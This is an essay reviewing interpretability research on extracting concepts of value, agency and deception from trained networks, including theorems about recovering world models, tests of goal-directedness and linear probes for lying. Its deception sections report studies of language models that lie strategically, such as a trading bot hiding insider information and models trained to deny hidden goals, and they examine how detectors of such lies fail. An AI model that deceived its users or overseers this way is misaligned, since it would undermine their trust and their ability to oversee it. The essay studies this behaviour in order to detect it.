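*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested concepts extracted from a model by teaching them to people, a check that the other studies lacked. The concepts came from Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. They appear to go beyond existing human chess knowledge. Four top grandmasters studied positions that exemplified each concept, and all four became better at solving such positions.

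The study is good evidence that the researchers found something in AlphaZero that people can learn, but weaker evidence that they have a theory of it, since a grandmaster may learn a pattern from examples without being able to define it. The study also tested only four players, and it measured how well they solved selected positions, not whether they won more games.

But game results could provide further evidence. If a concept is sound, players who learn it should find stronger moves and win more games. The rules of chess determine who has won, regardless of what AlphaZero, the researchers or the players believe, so a concept could prove correct even if it contradicted centuries of expert opinion.

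A theory of values can't be tested against an objective outcome like checkmate in chess. When a formula disagrees with people's choices, the formula may be wrong or the people may have chosen badly, and more data on their choices cannot settle which. The obvious substitute is to test the theory against what people endorse after careful thought, but that is still an opinion.

The Moral Machine formula meets most of the standards for an explicit account. It works as a theory without the network, predicts dilemmas that Agrawal and colleagues did not use to fit it, and has weights that settle conflicts between its principles. However, nobody found a concept in the network or described how the network works. The formula also describes only how internet users worldwide answer one kind of question, in which the outcomes are certain and the victims are reduced to a few visible traits. Many of its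 terms refer to which side the car is on, so it offers little help to a doctor with one spare ventilator and none to someone deciding whether to keep a promise.

Even within its narrow subject, the formula describes what people choose rather than what they would defend. A participant might be ashamed to see the term for criminals, but removing it would make the formula's predictions less accurate.

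## Reading agency from trained agents and their world models

Theories of choice such as the Moral Machine formula assume that someone is choosing, but they do not specify what distinguishes an agent from a system that merely behaves in regular ways. Trained networks might help clarify this distinction in two ways. Some act in games or simulated worlds, so researchers can study how they pursue goals. Others, especially language models, predict what people will say and do, so they may contain a concept of what another agent believes and wants.

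Evidence that a system pursues goals is not evidence that it represents other agents, or vice versa. A chess program may plan well without representing its opponent as having beliefs, and a language model may track what each character in a novel believes without pursuing any goal of its own.

### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve goals with several steps must have learned how its environment works, and that an outsider can recover that knowledge from the agent's choices alone.

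The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent always sees the current state and has at least two actions, and that the environment's rules never change. The world model to recover is the full set of probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

The agent receives its goals as instructions. A simple goal is to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form sequences, and a composite goal offers several sequences joined by "or". Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate. It must also choose without randomness. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the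 agent works inside or how developers trained it. Under these conditions, the error in each estimated probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to give the agent an either-or goal and watch its first move. Take an invented warehouse robot with a lever that opens a gate 70 per cent of the time, a figure the researcher does not know. The robot's goal is *either* to turn left first and then have the gate open at most k times in ten pulls, *or* to turn right first and then have it open more than k times. The turn makes no other difference, so it reveals which half of the goal the robot's policy treats as easier:

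| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left at k = 7. Subtracting a half from the switching point and dividing by the number of pulls gives an estimate of 6.5/10 = 0.65. The researcher can get this estimate without letting the robot touch the lever.

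Now suppose δ is 0.5, so the robot may pick the worse half of the goal whenever that half is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could then turn the wrong way at k = 6 or k = 7, but not at 5 or 8. The switch comes between 6 and 8, and the estimate is between 0.55 and 0.75.

More pulls make the estimate more accurate. Ten pulls correspond to a depth of 21, because each pull adds two steps and the turn adds one. For a perfect robot, the maximum error is then about 14.5 percentage points. With a thousand pulls, it falls to about 1.5 points for a perfect robot and 4.6 points for one with only a tenth of the best possible success rate. An agent that can pursue very long goals, even with a low success rate, must therefore have learned a good deal about its environment.

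The exceptions are rare events and short-sighted agents. For an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand, the maximum error with a thousand pulls is also about one in a thousand, so the estimate could be zero. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from an agent that pursues only goals for the very next step. Such a robot has to represent that the lever opens the gate more often than a button does, but it would behave identically whether the probabilities were 90 and 80 per cent or 9 and 8 per cent.

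Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For agents that had learned from 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 200. For agents with only 500 steps of experience, it never fell below 0.155, presumably because deeper goals cannot reveal what an agent has not learned. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents planned with explicit learned models, so the experiment shows only that the method can recover a model known to be there. The claim that agents without an explicit model also contain a world model depends on the proof.

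*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part. For random agents, δ must be below one half, because a robot that tosses a coin for its first turn and then does its best achieves at least half the best possible success rate, even though its turns reveal nothing.

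The result is an explicit account of the environment that people can read and check, but it does not describe agency. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem does not show how an agent uses its knowledge, or even whether it plans. The researcher also supplies the list of states. If a customer walks through the warehouse, the recovered model may contain the probability that she steps aside when the robot approaches, but it can include her beliefs about the robot only if the researcher defined them as part of the state.

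### Two tests for agents

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, ask how to tell whether something is an agent at all. They propose that an agent is a system that would change how it chooses if its actions had different effects. A rock that exactly fits a pipe blocks the water as well as any agent could, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

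pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70

and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change will go left. It will also go left if the ice becomes so slippery that p falls to 0.25.

The experimenter can then find out what the mouse wants by breaking links between cause and effect. If the mouse stops adapting to the ice when its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, its position mattered only as a means. Kenton and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm that takes the results of such experiments and returns a diagram of the decisions, the goals and the agents they belong to. They proved that the diagram is correct under five assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally.

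Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired its heater to cool the room. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process counts as an agent, while the finished network, whose weights no longer change, generally doesn't. A language model that can read about a change and adjust its behaviour might be an exception.

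Kenton and colleagues also used the test to challenge an earlier safety analysis. Kenton's co-author Tom Everitt and a different group of colleagues had proposed that developers reward a recommender system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. This was meant to remove the system's incentive to change the user's opinions. But if developers fit that model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model, and therefore the recommender's policy. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the system would then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

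Their test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree. They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random:

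MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(d | o) − log(1/m) ) ]

Here d is the decision the system actually makes, o is what it observes, m is the number of options, and the sum covers all its decisions. E is the average over the system's behaviour. Each π′ is a model of an agent that pursues the goal with a certain level of success and is otherwise as random as possible, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent.

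Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model of a cheese-seeking mouse also gives this move a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has the maximum MEG of 0.69, but so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because the cheese predicts its movements equally well.

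When the goal is unknown, one can search a family of possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues tested the known-goal and unknown-goal versions in a small grid world with a cliff and gusts of wind. Both scores fell as they made more of the moves random. The known-goal score also fell when they enlarged the target area, because success at an easy task is weak evidence that a system is pursuing a goal.

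The two tests can disagree. In a maze where the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that turns right only because its left leg is lame would have the full MEG of 0.69 for getting the cheese. But it would not be an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it would still turn right if an experimenter moved the cheese to the left. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that such interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones.

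The results of both tests depend on which variables the researcher includes. If Kenton and colleagues' diagram omits the real goal, the goal's immediate causes will look like goals instead, and a human and a robot assistant that share a goal are identified as a single agent. With MEG, any system that acts without randomness is maximally directed towards its own actions, so measuring whether a language model has the goal of producing exactly the text it produces would be uninformative. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both MacDermott and colleagues' definition and attempts to find goals inside networks, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong, since two researchers who choose the same variables will get the same score. But a theory of agency should explain which variables to choose, and neither test does.

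### A plan inside a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game from 250 million moves. The network was "model-free", meaning its developers had not given it an explicit world model to plan with. It solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving, as a planner would, but a complicated set of habits might have produced the same improvement.

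Researchers had usually defined planning as using an explicit world model to choose actions, which would have excluded this network. Bush and colleagues therefore adopted a looser definition, under which a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

The researchers guessed that the network would represent two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each fact's value is either one of the four directions or "never". To check, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. The probes could predict both facts from just the 32 activations that correspond to a square in one layer. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so they were probably reading the network's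 own calculations rather than computing the moves themselves.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and sometimes changed when the first attempt was blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for its first five moves, the arrows predicted its later moves steadily better.

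Finally, Bush and colleagues tried to change the agent's plan. They built 200 puzzles in which the player could walk by a short route or a long one, and 200 in which it could push a box along either. They then edited the activations, adding the probe's direction for "never" along the short route and for the appropriate arrow at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the player took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of the walking puzzles, compared with 28 to 34 per cent when they added random directions of similar size. For boxes, the figures were 56 to 81 per cent with the probe's directions and 4 to 32 per cent with random ones.

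This is better evidence than most work on reward models provides, because the edits produced a particular, complicated behaviour that the researchers had specified in advance. They found the concepts and described a good part of how the network uses them. The evidence that the network *evaluates* its plans is weaker, since it comes mostly from pictures of individual games. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but it is still unclear whether networks in general learn to plan.

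### What language models represent about other minds

Sokoban has no other agents in it. Researchers who look for a concept of other minds often study how language models handle stories about false beliefs, because these stories have a known right answer. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Someone who understands that Sally has a false belief will predict that she looks in the basket.

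*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that a system can pass the test without a concept of belief, by following the rule "people look for things where they last saw them". It proposes a stricter standard: changing what someone believes or wants in order to get them to act in a certain way. That requires a causal understanding of how mental states produce behaviour. According to the paper, language models can persuade without this understanding, so their success at influencing people is not good evidence that they have it.

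Looking inside the models gives more direct evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers gave false-belief stories to two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and trained probes on their activations. The models represented what a character believed separately from what the all-knowing reader of the story believed. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions changed how well the models did, including on tasks not used to train the probes. The models therefore seem to use these representations for more than one kind of task.

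But the representations of other people's beliefs shifted with changes in the prompt that should not have mattered, while the representation of the reader's own perspective was fairly stable. A written account of the models' concept of belief might therefore depend on how the story was told. *Agentic Large Language Models* also notes that a model which correctly predicts what another person thinks does not always act accordingly.

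*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) examines whether language models have a broader "social world model", with concepts of self and other, social commitment and beliefs about beliefs. It reports evidence that the models' reasoning about mental states is functionally integrated with their grasp of what speakers mean beyond the literal words. A shortcut for false-belief stories about marbles would be unlikely to help with irony or hints, so such integration would be a reason to think that a model has a general concept of other minds, though it would not reveal what that concept is.

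### Could a network correct a definition of agency?

In all of this work, the researchers started with their own definitions. Richens and colleagues specified the states and the goals, Bush and colleagues chose which two facts to look for, and anyone who trains a probe for beliefs has to label what each character believes. The definitions of Kenton and MacDermott and their colleagues are theories that don't depend on any particular model, but they came from philosophy and the mathematics of causation rather than from inside a network. None of these results has replaced a definition of agency or required anyone to correct one. Bush and colleagues changed the definition of planning before they examined their agent, not because of what they found.

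The study by Bush and colleagues nevertheless comes closest. They defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, but they decoded a map with arrows on squares, which doesn't show which box to push first. The network may store the order somewhere else. If it doesn't, it chooses the order as it acts, and either it has no plan by their definition or the definition is too narrow. They also found that the network searches differently from the planning methods commonly used in reinforcement learning.

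In a more ambitious experiment, researchers could train one network to predict many kinds of system, such as bacteria, thermostats, markets, mice and people. Predicting some of them by their goals and the rest by their mechanics would probably be efficient, because a goal remains informative in situations the network has not seen. The researchers would look for this division without telling the network or the probes which systems are agents, then compare it with the existing definitions. The lame mouse would be a good test case, because the definitions disagree about it. So would Wentworth's ideal market, which nobody can exploit but which has no utility function. If the network's division matched neither definition, but predicted how new systems respond to interventions better than both, researchers would have a reason independent of their own intuitions to revise their definitions.

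MacDermott and colleagues hope to measure a network's goal-directedness towards its own internal states. The variables that describe its goal would then come from the network instead of the researcher, which would address the main weakness of their measure.

Such an experiment could fail because the network might have no general concept of an agent. Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that a competent agent among other agents must know how they respond to it, but a long list of probabilities would meet that requirement. The network might also divide up the systems in many ways, and researchers would need some idea of agency to recognise the relevant one.

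A method that needs a rough idea of agency at the start can still work. Chemists first identified acids by their sour taste, and later defined them in terms of protons, which could overrule taste. They accepted the new definition because it explained and predicted chemical reactions. Similarly, to be accepted, a definition of agency extracted from a network would have to correctly predict what systems do when someone changes the consequences of their actions.

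## Reading models for a concept of deception

Deception normally involves two agents, one of which gives the other a false belief. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives a traditional definition in which the deceiver does this on purpose, knowing or thinking that the belief is false. A lie is a statement that the speaker thinks is false and wants the listener to believe. Unlike deception, lying doesn't require the listener to end up with a false belief.

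One can also deceive without lying. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but she had a date with him last night.

AI researchers usually want to detect *strategic* deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines this as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. The definition requires a purpose but not success, since a failed attempt by an AI system would also be alarming. It excludes honest mistakes, including the invented facts that chatbots state in apparent good faith.

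### What a model would have to contain

These definitions involve the speaker's belief, the speaker's intention and the listener's belief, which can come apart:

| Case | Speaker believes the statement | Speaker intends a false belief | Listener ends up with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary's reply | Yes | Yes | Yes, if John falls for it |
| A prisoner invents a hiding place for his comrade, who happens to be there | No | Yes | No |
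| An actor says a line | No | No | No |
| An honest mistake | Yes | No | Yes |

The prisoner is from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre. He lies, but what he says is true and the guards catch his comrade.

To read deception from a network, researchers would need to find whether it represents a statement as false, what effect it is aiming for, and what it expects the listener to believe. There is already some evidence that language models represent other people's beliefs. Researchers would also need to show that the network chose its words because of their expected effect on the listener, as a deceiver does.

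A model's concept of deception is different from a sign that the model is deceiving someone now. To predict Iago's next line in *Othello*, a language model probably needs some concept of deception, and the feature for that concept might also be active when the model honestly explains how a fraud works. A model that is lying might have no feature that represents its own lying. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. The program may find each one by searching through moves, without representing discovered attacks in general. Most research has looked for signs that a model is deceiving someone, but an explicit account of deception would have to come from the model's concept of it.

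### Training a probe

The usual tool is a linear probe, which calculates

P(deceptive) = σ(w·h + b)

from the activations h, often averaged over the words of a response. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples.

One source of labels is a list of true and false statements, such as "A triangle has three sides" and a version with the wrong number. A probe trained on these learns what distinguishes statements that the network represents as true. Another source is pairs of instructions, where the network processes the same statement once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. The statement's wording is identical, so any difference in the network's activations on it must come from the instruction.

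### The search for knowledge without labels

People cannot label statements when they don't know the answers themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore tried to do without labels. They wrote out each yes–no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻), and trained a probe to give each version a probability p of being true. The probe never learned which answer was right. Training only minimised the average of

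[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to one, and the second penalises indecision. A probe that gives both versions 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average activations of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version's activations, and did the same for the "No" versions, so that the probe could not simply detect the last word.

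The method, contrast-consistent search, answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly, while the models' own answers were correct 67.2 per cent of the time. When the researchers put wrong answers in the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the method's accuracy did not fall. The method seemed to detect information about the correct answer inside the model even when the model's output was wrong.

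Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a low loss gives no reason to think a probe has found truth. Take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe give x⁺ the probability h and x⁻ the probability 1 − h. If h is 1, the loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min{1, 0}² = 0, and if h is 0, it is [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min{0, 1}² = 0. A probe for even numbers of letters therefore has the same loss as a perfect probe for truth.

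The theorem shows that such probes are possible, not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments as well. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of them sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another experiment, the prompt mentioned that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. (Farquhar and colleagues admit that these probes may only have checked whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer.)

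They expect cleverer consistency tests to have the same problem. A network that predicts text by many different people benefits from representing what each of them believes, and those beliefs are also consistent. Logic alone can't distinguish the network's own beliefs from its representation of what one of those people believes.

### Probes for strategic deception

Later deception probes mostly use labels. In the best-known study, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on contrasting instructions and tested them on a model's own responses in scenarios that encouraged it to lie for some goal. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information.

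On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes reportedly reached an AUC of 0.999 and caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2 per cent. The probes also responded to scenarios that were merely about deception, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect the topic.

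In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) told Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions falsely, but they gave the correct answer anyway in 29 to 41 per cent of cases. Deception probes separated these correct answers from honest ones as well as they separated the lies from honest ones, with an AUC of at least 0.998 for both. The probes were therefore detecting the effect of the instruction, which could be an intention to deceive or only a trace of the prompt.

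### Do the probes work in new settings?

Kumar's probes also transferred badly. In the largest model, the probe trained on instructions had an AUC of 0.46 on role-played deception. On a set of answers that contradicted the model's apparent beliefs, its AUC was 0.147, so it usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. The same model's probes fell to chance on answers in the style of a pirate or of Shakespeare, but after training on four such styles, they scored about 0.98 on four others.

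Other work suggests that no single probe works well for every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in probe performance. A universal probe improved the AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight would have improved it by 0.108. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) found that probes rely heavily on surface features of their training data. Yoo and Skapars had a language model read examples of each main pattern in the activations and keep the patterns that looked like a general contrast between honesty and deception. Training probes on those patterns alone closed 78 per cent of the gap to the best achievable transfer on one test and 25 per cent on another.

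*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful explanation of the failures. Probes trained on one kind of truth worked well on others, including definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They were close to chance (about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. But one probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, so a general direction exists, even though training on any one dataset misses it.

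The network may not use that direction. When Ying and colleagues added it to a smaller model's activations, the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones fell slightly, whereas adding most of the directions specific to one kind of truth raised it. All the test questions were factual, which may have favoured the specific directions. Still, the study gives much stronger evidence that researchers can find a general direction for truth than that they can describe what the network does with it.

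Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the most impressive transfer in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 types, most of which contrast cases where the assistant contradicted something already established in the conversation with cases where it did not. Their most powerful probe is a small transformer that reads many words and several layers at once. They tested it on two models with hidden goals. Both models denied having a particular goal, but only one had it. With the models' reasoning removed, nothing in the text distinguished the lie from the honest denial. The probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials, with an AUC of 0.995. It had not been trained to tell these two models apart, so it was presumably detecting something that these lies shared with ordinary ones.

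This contrasts sharply with the results of Cooney and colleagues for similar models. In their tests, detectors based on activations or word probabilities had a typical balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when models lied because a prompt told them to, but only 0.50 (the same as guessing) to 0.65 when training had taught them to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that their probes are highly effective in the same setting, so much of the earlier failure probably came from narrow training data and simple probes.

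Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, had less success when lies and honest replies had the same wording. They studied the reply "I do not know the answer." to hazardous questions, which is a lie only if the model knows the answer. They made directions by contrasting the activations of models playing dishonest and honest characters. These directions responded mainly to the wording of a denial, and on two of four models the main ones separated lies from identical honest replies no better than random directions might. They made another direction by contrasting questions that a model could answer with questions that nobody could, each followed by the same denial. It worked on two models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. This direction tracks whether the model knows the answer, which is only one part of deception.

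A probe with a high AUC can also miss most cases of deception when the false-alarm rate has to be low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 per cent of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, but only 18.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. Someone monitoring millions of honest conversations might need a rate far below 1 per cent.

### Who labels the examples?

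All of these scores assume that the labels are right. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that nobody can yet be confident of this for strategic deception. Testing a detector requires examples known to be deceptive and others known to be honest. Whether an example is deceptive depends on what the model believes and intends, so the person labelling the examples has to know already what the detector was supposed to reveal.

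Behaviour often doesn't show whether an agent misleads others out of instinct or habit, or because of what it expects them to think. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. A dog that whines at the door in order to play in the garden could be doing either. If it never gives up the trick, even when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. Researchers have trained a language model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, and Smith and colleagues think it is probably more like the opossum than the poker player.

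Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is being deceptive. One benchmark tells the model that it is a secret agent guarding classified documents, then has the President ask about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that all was well, but it also described its own rigid posture and adrenaline, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. These responses make it hard to say that Gemini was trying to deceive anyone.

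A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they had great difficulty persuading it otherwise. But when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it stopped as soon as they said it could. A dataset that labels "I am Qwen" as a lie may therefore contain sincere statements.

We can often work out what someone believes from what she wants and what she does. This works for animals too, because we can safely assume that they want food and safety. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, if anything. In an ordinary conversation its statements are also its only actions, so we have no separate behavior to check them against. If it contradicts itself across two conversations, either statement could be the lie.

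### Ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues considered five workarounds and thought each had some value but none was sufficient. The first is to ignore intention and detect statements the model believes are false. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this, counting a model as believing something if the conversation clearly establishes it, if the model says it once the pressure to deny it is gone, or if the model could hardly have done well in training without learning it. These criteria are much easier to apply than a test for intention, but they still require judgements about belief, and it is unclear whether a character's lines in a role-play count as false statements.

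A detector of false statements would also miss Mary, who said nothing false. Smith and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions and checking the answers instead. Hollinsworth and colleagues use their probe in much the same way. They add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the reply, and compare the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". Mary could truthfully answer "Yes", but if asked whether she had meant to mislead John, she would have to lie to keep up the deception. With a model, this works only if the model represents its earlier answer as misleading.

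Another workaround is to take the labels from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it will trick the user, there is little doubt about its intention. But a detector tested only on such cases may be recognising the written plan rather than the intention to deceive, and more capable models may not need to write as much down.

Researchers can also train a model to hold a known belief and then to lie about it, but they still have to check that it acquired the belief, which is the original problem. Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence, in seven existing families of models trained to behave in hidden ways, that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 models of their own and checked that the models' reasoning revealed the hidden beliefs. One was taught that the user is a woman. It translated the user's sentences into French with feminine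 endings, but when asked, it denied knowing the user's gender. This is strong evidence of lying, because the model acts on a belief that it denies. However, the check selects models whose lies can already be detected in at least one way, as the researchers acknowledge. It also favours detectors that read the reasoning, which partly explains why a language model that did so was the most accurate, at 0.82.

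A fourth option is to study agents that misbehave without being set up to. Agents take real actions that can contradict their words, but their behaviour is harder to explain, and a program that has learned to satisfy a grader may be acting by reflex. The last option is to hope that probes trained on simple lies will also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody could demonstrate it without reliable examples of strategic deception, and that a company would be unlikely to halt a product over an alarm it couldn't check.

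They also propose a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally good players could compete in a game that rewards lying, with only one of them able to consult the detector. If that player wins more than half the time, the detector is useful. But the detector might have learned only to recognise who has been given the liar's role, so it would have to work in other games too.

### A classifier for an existing definition

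None of this work has produced a better definition of deception. Researchers took their definitions from philosophy and ordinary usage, simplified them, and trained classifiers to match. Hollinsworth and colleagues narrowed their target to known falsehoods to make labelling easier, not because of anything they had found in a network. The method also leaves little room to correct the definition, because researchers normally treat a mismatch between a probe's output and a label as the probe's error.

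Networks seem to represent sycophantic lies differently from other falsehoods, but this separation probably reflects how companies train chatbots more than the nature of deception. Ying and colleagues found that the separation was smaller before chatbot training. In Llama 70B, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 before that training and 0.62 after it. The training did not change what makes something a sycophantic lie, so the separation is probably not a good reason to treat flattery as a separate kind of dishonesty.

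Philosophers could still try a probe on cases they disagree about. Suppose a student tells the dean that she did not plagiarise an essay, although both of them know that she did and she does not expect to be believed. Some philosophers call this a lie, while others say it is not one because she does not intend to deceive. A probe trained on clear cases would give her denial a score, which might show whether the network represents it more like a lie or a line in a play. But philosophers whose view the score contradicted could reasonably reply that the network had learned the distinction from people who were just as confused about it.

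## Why one model supports many accounts

Several incompatible accounts can fit the same data equally well, even when the people who supplied the data know exactly what they mean. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence determines it uniquely. Much of what researchers want to extract from trained models is not identifiable.

When several reward functions fit the data, the ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose as long as they all give the same result for that purpose (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). A theory of value can tolerate less ambiguity than a predictor can, because people also want to apply it in new circumstances and use it to criticise their own choices.

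### Scores without a common scale

A reward model's predicted choices depend only on differences in score, so any amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone cancels out:

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that rewards that differ only by such an amount also produce the same optimal chatbot under the usual training objective. People who only want to predict choices or train a chatbot can therefore ignore c(x).

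When a reward model is trained only on choices between replies to the same prompt, its scores don't show how raters would rank replies to different prompts. Suppose the model gives 4 to a clear explanation of a tax form and 2 to a reply that comforts a bereaved user. Adding 3 to the score of every reply to the bereaved user would reverse that order without changing any predicted choice, so the two scores are no evidence that the raters valued tax advice above comfort.

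In practice the offsets are not arbitrary. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models to select the best 30 per cent of a pool of responses to 378 prompts. People had rated the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected responses averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each reward score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points, so the offsets must have contained some information about quality.

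Three of the six models had learned only from pairs, so their training objective did not determine the offsets. The information in the offsets presumably came from the base model or from the way networks generalise. It may be useful for filtering data, but it is weak evidence of what the raters valued.

Ratings of single responses can supply information that comparisons leave out. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models to match the average rating for each prompt as well as the differences within it, the selected responses improved by about 0.1 points. The models trained only on the differences ranked responses to a single prompt slightly better, so a leaderboard based on such rankings would have favoured them.

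### Rewarding the journey or the destination

More ambiguity arises when an agent takes several steps and can receive a reward for each one. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The agent maximises the total, in which a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Potential shaping* adds this to the reward for every step:

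γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ can assign any number to each state, except that final states must get zero.

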